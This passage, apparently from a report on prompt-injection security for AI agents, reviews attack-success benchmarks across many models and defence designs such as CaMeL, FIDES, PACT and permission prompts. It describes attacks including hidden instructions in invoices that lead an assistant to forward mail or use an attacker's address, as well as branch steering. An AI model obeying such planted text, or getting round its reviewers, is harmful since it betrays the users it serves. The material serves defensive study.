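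Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another, because they tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used. They also helped the attacker a lot by allowing many attempts with plenty of computing power and, in the automated attacks on detectors, by showing how confident the detector was. Someone emailing the bookkeeper's firm would not get that feedback, but could buy the same assistant, practise on it at home and send the firm only the email that worked.

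People were better attackers than the automated search in this study. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. GPT-Red's later result against GPT-5.1 suggests that automated attackers have since caught up, at least inside a company with OpenAI's computing resources.

The study shows that a determined attacker could break these defences, but not that they have no effect. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because many real attacks are crude. Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences restricts the agent's actions by design.

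Later models have proved harder to attack by these methods. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used an automated search on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. The best attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, but only about 5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5. With four independent attempts, it succeeded at least once in 30% of the GPT-5 cases. (Four attempts at exactly 5% could give no more than 20%, so the two measures probably count attempts differently.)

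Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5, but the poisoned tool descriptions that Zhou and colleagues tuned on small models did work on GPT-5.5. Whether an attack transfers to a different model therefore seems to depend on the type of attack. If it doesn't transfer, the attacker needs access to the target model to practise on, and the model's developer might notice.

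### OpenAI's results from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

Developers now publish results for successive models, and comparing their scores on the same test can show whether training helps. OpenAI pays for and runs most of its own tests. In one that hid known attacks in search results and other tool output, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of attacks, GPT-5.2 57%, GPT-5.4 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91%. OpenAI then retired the test because recent models did too well on it.

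OpenAI's newer test uses GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks (in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions) and 3.77% of indirect ones. The failure rate for direct attacks therefore gives little idea of how safe an agent is when it reads strangers' mail.

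OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful indirect attacks therefore fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

This test probably overstates Astra's resistance somewhat, because OpenAI used the GPT-Red method both to train the model and to attack it. For another test in the card, OpenAI collaborated with Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, which supplied 1,810 attacks from public contests held earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on.

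The failure rate fell by about 94% in OpenAI's test, and the attack success rate fell by about 69% in Gray Swan's. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar attacks. Even Gray Swan's test was not adaptive, since the contestants wrote their attacks before Astra existed.

The evidence on the cheaper models is less clear. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resist injection substantially better than their predecessors. But *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a blog's analysis of the card that puts GPT-6 Luna at 95.80%. That means a failure rate of 4.20%, which is higher than the 2.94% TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have changed the test between the two models, or one of these second-hand figures may be wrong.

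### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, the companies' own programming agents. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each per model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as stealing private data or committing financial fraud. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, a similar setting, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

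The test also covered both products with these protections off. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol then rose to 19.03%, so Auto-review appears to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The average for the Claude models was 0.09%, which across three models would be 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode so few attacks to stop that the test provides strong evidence about the models' own resistance but very little about auto mode's effectiveness.

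Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might carry over to other Claude models more easily than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic had months to correct the older model's weaknesses, and if it did, attacks that relied on them would fail against its successors. Nobody tuned an attack against any of the models in the results, so the most important question by Nasr and colleagues' standard, whether a model resists attacks tuned against it, remains open.

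Anthropic mentions two other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser with its own software, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and the new version might do better.

The true success rate may be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so about 0.42% is a 95% upper bound on the true rate.

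But the 720 attempts may not be independent, because Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. If a model that resists an attack once always resists it, the nine repeats add no information, and the test effectively has 72 observations. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷² = 0.05 then gives an upper bound of about 4.1%, ten times the bound for 720 independent attempts.

The right figure is probably between the two, since models vary somewhat from run to run. Writing new scenarios would help lower the bound more than repeating the old ones. Both bounds also assume that future attacks resemble the 72 in the test, so neither covers a criminal who invents a different kind of attack.

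Willison wrote of the result in August 2026 that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he still recommended a sandbox wherever an agent might attract an attacker. According to Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Rehberger also reported in August a success rate of 60 to 80% against auto mode on a small sample. He used a different kind of attack from the one Trajectory Labs had tested.

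### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, produced much higher rates. PromptArmor, a security company, built and ran the test itself. It benefits from alarming results, just as model developers benefit from reassuring ones.

The company took realistic office jobs from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. Attack success rates ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The average across the 21 models in the original set was 34.9%.

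All the models faced the same test, which allows some comparisons between a developer's earlier and later models. The margins are PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% (± 4.0) | Grok 4.7: 33.3% (± 6.7) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% (± 6.7) | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% (± 6.8) | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% (± 6.5) |
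| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% (± 6.9) | GLM-5.3: 37.1% (± 6.8) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% (± 6.6) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% (± 7.1) |

The xAI and OpenAI models improved much more than the others. The changes at Alibaba and Z.ai are small enough to be chance, and Moonshot's newer model did clearly worse than its predecessor. A new version therefore doesn't automatically resist injection better. Resistance seems to improve when developers work on it.

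The confidence intervals may be too narrow for the same reason as in the Trajectory Labs test. Every percentage on the leaderboard fits a whole number of successes out of 210. PromptArmor's notes appear to describe five runs per case, so 210 runs would cover only 42 different cases. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be 5 successes, all of which could have come from a single case.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in all of these tests, and its results show why rates from different tests can't be compared. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, 5.83% or 19.03% in Trajectory Labs' test depending on the setting, and 33.3% in FrontierBreach. In Gray Swan's test, the rate was 27.0% over 15 attempts. The tests differed in their attacks, tasks, safeguards and number of attempts. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 10.0% in FrontierBreach, a month or more after Anthropic had reported no successful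 attacks in auto mode. Readers can use FrontierBreach, with its wide margins, to compare the safety of Anthropic's and Google's models, but they can't compare Anthropic's zero with Google's 2.4%.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

The earlier calculation for 50 hostile emails also applies to FrontierBreach's lowest rate, 2.4%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. But the rate is uncertain, and the chance ranges from about 18% at the lower end of PromptArmor's interval (0.2%) to about 99% at the upper end (4.6%).

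In practice, repeated attempts succeed less often than this formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that in one test without safeguards, from a system card Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and would be practically certain to succeed within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it to 57.1%. Evidently some targets withstood every attempt, while others were compromised early.

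The 91% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps trying similar texts on one well-defended agent, but it could be too low for one who learns from each failure, as the adaptive attackers did.

An attacker may also not care which firm he robs. If he sends one email to each of 100 firms whose assistants have a 2.4% failure rate against his attack, he will succeed 2.4 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The bookkeeper faces a 2.4% risk from that one email, which she might accept.

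## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Training makes injections less likely to work, but an attacker who succeeds can still use every tool the model has. Designers can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do by separating the part of the agent that chooses actions from the part that reads untrusted text.

### Two models instead of one

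In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1, and have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends an instruction to display VAR2. It refers to both texts only by name, so a hostile sentence in the email never enters its context window.

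The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can verify it is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a programming mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw. An attacker who can't choose the action can still choose a value that the action uses. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. If someone has planted hostile text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there.

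### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a system that addresses this flaw. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python, chosen because language models already write Python well. The program lists the tool calls and shows how the result of each feeds into the next.

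A custom interpreter then runs the program, breaking the code into a tree of small operations and carrying them out one by one. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and requires the answer in a set format, such as an email address.

The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The researchers call these tags capabilities. A value derived from other values inherits their origins, so an address taken from a stranger's email is as untrusted as the email.

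Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy for that tool. In Willison's example, the policy always lets the program fetch email but lets it send email only to trusted recipients. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user. The check does not rely on a model to detect hostile text, so rewording an attack does not help it pass.

The design may also improve privacy. Only the planning needs a very capable model, so a company could use an online model to plan and a smaller one on its own computers to read the documents. The online model's provider would then never see the documents' contents.

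### The invoice assistant under CaMeL

When the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the day's invoices, the planning model might write a program like this:

```
rows = []
for message in search_email(received="today"):
    for file in message.attachments:
        row = ask_quarantined_model(
            "Find the supplier, total and due date",
            file, output_schema=InvoiceRow)
        rows.append(row)
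show_user(rows)
```

One attachment contains the pale paragraph with the request for old mail. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't search the mailbox, and it must return a supplier, a total and a due date. The interpreter then moves on to the next file. The program has no line that sends anything, and the attacker can't add one because the planning model finished the program before any model read the attachment.

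The next day, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to email the supplier of the largest invoice and query the total. The program for this task takes the supplier's address from the invoice, where the attacker has put his own. The dual-model pattern alone would allow the message. CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that the address came from an outsider's file, so it blocks the call or prompts the bookkeeper for approval. It would do the same for an honest supplier whose address appears only on the invoice, so she would have to approve that message or add the supplier to a trusted list first.

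| What the attacker wants | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old mail forwarded to him | Fails | The plan has no step that forwards mail |
| The query sent to his address | CaMeL blocks the message or asks the bookkeeper | The address came from an outsider's file |
| A change to another supplier's row | Fails | The quarantined model reads each file in a separate call |
| A false total in his own row | Succeeds | The plan has to report what the invoice contains |
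| A false account number saved for later | Depends on the notes | The protection lasts only if the notes keep their tags |

CaMeL controls where information goes and which actions it can influence, but cannot verify that the information is true. The attacker can get a false total into the summary without prompt injection by printing it on the invoice.

### What the protection costs

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark to compare it with their own defence, PACT. They report security as a percentage, which the table converts to a number of successful attacks.

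| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 2 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 3 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 1 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 1 of 27 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 3 of 27 | 0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the test, but the agents completed 36% to 51% fewer tasks with it. The undefended agents had already resisted at least 24 of the 27 attacks, so the security gain seems small for the number of tasks lost. However, the test included no adaptive attacks. CaMeL's protection does not depend on an attack's wording, so its main benefit is against attacks missing from the benchmark.

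The loss of usefulness may also be smaller than the table suggests. Fan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system and used older models, while CaMeL needs a model that can write a good plan without seeing the data. CaMeL's developers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in completed tasks from such designs at up to 30%.

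Kolluri and colleagues also note that these designs use more tokens than defences based on training or filters. In the invoice example, a day with twelve attachments requires twelve calls to the quarantined model, plus the planning. The checks themselves take little time. Fan and colleagues found that PACT's checks took under 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

Someone also has to write and update the policies, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is an important limitation. Willison worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself after two decades in application security.

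### Six design patterns

CaMeL tries to protect an agent that can do many kinds of tasks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend more limited agents and describe six ways to build them. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

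| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but the agent can't use the results either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for his own document |
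| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Falsify a value that the planner uses |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The framework removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search that the request started |

Context minimisation protects against a hostile request from the user, such as an attempt to get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the framework deletes the request before the model writes its answer from the results.

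A fixed plan gives weak protection if the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. They prefer a design for this assistant in which a separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list of categories, so that a hostile file can affect only what happens to itself.

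### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, a method from older computer security research. The system labels every piece of data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it and checks them before an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft.

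FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into a new text *z*, then *z* is trusted only if both sources are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm and Alder Ltd may read Alder's invoice, and the firm and Birch Ltd may read Birch's. Only the firm is on both lists, so if the assistant writes a comparison of the suppliers' prices, it may show the comparison to the bookkeeper but may not send it to either supplier.

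FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies. An integrity policy allows an action with consequences only if everything that influenced it is trusted. A confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. Under the confidentiality policy alone, a hostile email might still inject instructions that get the agent to send a message, but the attacker can't use that message to obtain data he has no right to read.

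If an agent reads a stranger's email directly, the email's untrusted label spreads to everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES therefore stores a tool result under a name, as in the dual-model pattern, but only if showing the result to the planner would change the planner's own label. The planner can still request the text, but reading it tightens the limits on what the planner may do next.

The planner can also ask an isolated model a narrow question, such as whether an invoice is overdue. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so an attacker may be able to make it wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The policy can therefore allow the agent to act on the answer.

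With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. The larger gain with o1 suggests better planning recovers some of the lost usefulness.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, however, one to four of the 27 attacks succeeded against FIDES, depending on the model. Different policies could explain the gap. The labels guarantee only that the agent follows its rules, so an attack can still succeed if a rule is missing or a label is wrong.

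### Progent's privilege rules

*Progent* (2025) describes a simpler kind of limit, which developers can add to an existing agent by wrapping its tools in a policy check. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), its rules allow or forbid a tool call under stated conditions and specify what to do when they block one. A rule for the invoice assistant, written here in plain words instead of Progent's own format, could be:

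```
ALLOW   send_email
IF      every recipient is in the firm's address book
        and the message has no attachment
ELSE    block the call and ask the bookkeeper
```

If the hostile invoice gets the model to try to send old mail to an unknown address, the call fails the first condition. The framework blocks it, and the bookkeeper sees a question about a recipient she doesn't recognise.

The rule checks who the recipient is but not where that value came from. Suppose the firm's address book includes a customer who competes with one of the firm's suppliers. That customer could plant text asking the assistant to send him the supplier's prices, and the rule would allow the message. Information flow control would block it because the customer is not allowed to read those prices. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not stop the assistant from giving a false total in its reply.

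Writing good rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so Progent can have a language model write them for each request and revise them as the task develops. For the afternoon's summary, the model could forbid sending messages, and the next day it could allow a message to one supplier. But *Extending the Formalism* warns that a hostile tool result might lead the model to loosen the rules. An attacker would then try to fool the model that writes the rules instead of the one running the agent.

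### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to these designs is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has read something. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug that a customer reported has to read the report to learn which part of the program to open, and what it finds there determines the next step. A planner given only the words "fix this bug" can't plan those steps in advance.

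In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these context-dependent tasks. Their examples include following the instructions in a project's introductory file or configuration files. They judged that 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed, including CaMeL, could not support such tasks without human help. The seven they judged could do so include FIDES and Progent.

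This was a judgement about designs, but Wang and colleagues also tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini on AgentPI, a benchmark they built. Its tasks require the agent to take a value from what it reads, choose between branches, do a calculation, or follow instructions from a source the user has approved. Progent almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed a value or faked the condition for a branch. It also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks with no attack, although the researchers had classed it as able to support them. The test did not include CaMeL or FIDES.

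Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are less worried about office assistants. They think it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions an email assistant takes, or in what order, so a sufficiently flexible plan would barely limit what the assistant can do. Most of the bookkeeper's requests fit this description. If she wants to query every invoice that is more than 10% higher than last month's, the plan can include the comparison.

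When she asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email says, she lets the email's text determine what the assistant does. If an attacker has broken into the accountant's mailbox, or the email quotes a stranger's message, the assistant has to work out which sentences she meant to approve.

Long tasks often have smaller versions of this problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that a new approval or an expired permission can properly change what an agent should do next. Detectors have trouble with such messages too. The paper tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by a single clause claiming some authority. The detector scored a random email with the clause higher than a random one without it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

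### Approving a source once

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like CaMeL. Those studies counted a task as failed if the policy blocked a necessary action, but let the undefended agent act without asking anyone. Many real products ask the user before taking important actions, so the researchers measure how many approvals an agent needs and what share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each.

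The Prudentia agent adds two features to FIDES. It tells the planner the policies so the planner can avoid steps that would require approval. It also lets the user approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can do all ten without asking again.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than other designs, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when it could not ask for approval. Endorsement helps with the tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, but it also removes the protection against everything in the endorsed text. If the bookkeeper endorses an invoice without noticing the pale paragraph, the assistant will trust that paragraph too.

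### Tracking each argument of a tool call

Fan and colleagues address the objection by applying a different rule to each part of a tool call. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss, the page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. Blocking every call influenced by the page would prevent the agent from sending the summary, while allowing them all would let text on the page change the recipient.

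Their system, PACT, gives each argument of a tool call a role. Recipients, web addresses and account numbers are targets, for example, and the text of a message is content. PACT ranks sources from most to least trusted as fixed trusted values, the user, tool output and outside material. A value derived from several sources gets the lowest of their ranks. Before a call, PACT checks that

trust(value) ≥ trust required for its role.

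PACT allows content from outside sources, so the summary passes its check, but a recipient taken from the web page fails. It tracks where each value came from throughout the task, so an attacker can't make an address look trustworthy by passing it through several tools first.

On the three models Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT stopped all 27 attacks and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 28.9% to 30.9%. For two other models, PACT's security is listed as 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in a table.

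Fan and colleagues overstate how new this is when they write that FIDES and CaMeL check each tool call as a whole. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message, and Willison's example of a CaMeL policy checks only the recipient. PACT is more distinctive in assigning the roles automatically, so nobody has to write a policy for every tool.

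On 20 real MCP tools, PACT automatically assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. Even with perfect labels, it would not stop harmful text in a field that is allowed to hold outside content, or an attack that gets the model to use a dangerous tool with values from trusted sources.

### Influence is not permission

Some defences estimate what influenced an action instead of recording where each value came from. They might remove the outside text and measure how much less likely the model is to propose the same action. If the outside text influenced the action more than the user's request did, the action looks suspicious.

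*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the result must influence the payment, but the user has still chosen who gets the money.

The researchers built 24 pairs of cases with the same action and user permission. In one version of each pair, the user supplied a necessary value, and in the other, a legitimate tool did. They scored both versions with two models, Llama and Gemma. The action looked more like an attack when the tool supplied the value, in all 24 pairs and with both models. With a simple cut-off, the decision changed in 20 pairs with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from allowing the action to flagging it.

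Unauthorised actions scored worse on average than authorised ones, but the harmless change of source moved the average score further than switching from an authorised action to an unauthorised one. When Ahad and colleagues set the cut-off so that it flagged no legitimate action, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

In tests of complete defences, a monitor called AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to 0% on one set of 200 inputs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent still makes a tool call when outside text has less control, did better in a live test with conflicting outside text. The unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without it and 2.9% with it, with no clear loss of authorised results.

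Ahad and colleagues did not test CaMeL or PACT, which record origins directly and so avoid errors in estimating influence. But a value's recorded origin does not show whether its use is permitted either. PACT treats account numbers as targets, so it might block Alice's number because a tool supplied it. PACT can make an exception if a trusted procedure approves the value, but someone has to decide which procedures to trust.

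Other systems that track where data came from have the same difficulty. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts how many untrusted sources in a row a value has passed through, and treats two or more as a sign that someone is disguising an injection. But an agent doing ordinary research can produce the same pattern by following a link in an email to a web page and taking a figure from it. *ARGUS* (2026) audits the agent's reasons just before any action that changes something, and allows or blocks the action. This lets the agent respond to what it reads, but the audit has to distinguish good reasons from ones an attacker planted.

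### Plans with branches

A planner can also prepare for several situations in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner writes a program with branches for different situations, such as a website showing a cookie notice, and a separate model looks at the screen to see which branch applies.

An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan, but can trick the agent into taking the wrong one. The paper calls this branch steering. For example, a malicious advertisement might look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it while following its plan correctly.

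*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that the branching plans gave almost no protection against branch steering. In 74 attack set-ups, the attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted CaMeL and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The researchers' design, COBRA, also fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced attack success to 0% and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. The researchers wrote both the benchmark and the defence, so attackers who tailor their methods to COBRA might do better.

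### Shell commands and existing products

Most of these designs assume that the framework can predict what a tool call will do. Sending an email has a predictable effect, but a shell command can start other programs, open files and contact websites that its text doesn't name. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors what a command does while it runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. It adds the labels of those files and sites to the command's label. It holds back file changes until the command finishes and checks each network request before it leaves. If a command has read both a stranger's web page and the firm's private files, Flowsh blocks a request to an outside site and lets the agent ask for approval.

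Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a note that an agent writes after reading a stranger's email is still untrusted in later sessions. This would help against memory poisoning. But the labels are broad. Flowsh assumes that a command reads every file it opens in full, and it gives all of GitHub a single label by default, although thousands of unrelated people write there.

No attack succeeded against Flowsh in 19 prompt injection cases, even when the researchers let the attacker fully control the model's output after the injection. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

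It is unconfirmed whether any major product relies on CaMeL, FIDES or a similar design as its main protection. Microsoft researchers published FIDES with its code, and Kim and colleagues built their prototype with GitHub's development kit for Copilot, but neither shows that a Microsoft product uses such a design. Kim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that coding agents mainly rely on approval requests and sandboxes.

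## Permission prompts, automatic review and sandboxes

Today's coding agents use simpler limits than CaMeL or FIDES. Before a risky action, the framework can ask the user for permission or have another language model review the action instead. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, which blocks some actions even if the user or the reviewing model approves them.

### Asking the user

A permission prompt pauses the agent and shows the user what it is about to do. The user can then stop anything they recognise as wrong, including actions no rule anticipated. The bookkeeper, for example, may know that her firm has never dealt with a certain address. But each prompt interrupts her, and the agent has to wait if she is at lunch.

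Most prompts show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a project's set-up script. The command looks routine, but the script can contain any code. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that the paper examined. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information.

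A user may also approve more than they realise. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, even outside the folder where Claude Code started.

Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere in the task. Emailing a spreadsheet looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent copied the payroll into it ten steps earlier. The paper also cites older research that found few people paid attention to permission screens when installing ordinary software.

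### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but the two rates are not directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan just to get a different design.

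Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

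Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also checked the commands, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943. The other 110, about one in ten, got past both.

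Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and some may have cared mostly about finishing the task. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article that announced auto mode as the new default.

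People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions.

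Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among perhaps dozens of ordinary ones. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 54%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not improve judgement. Fatigue may matter little over such a short session.

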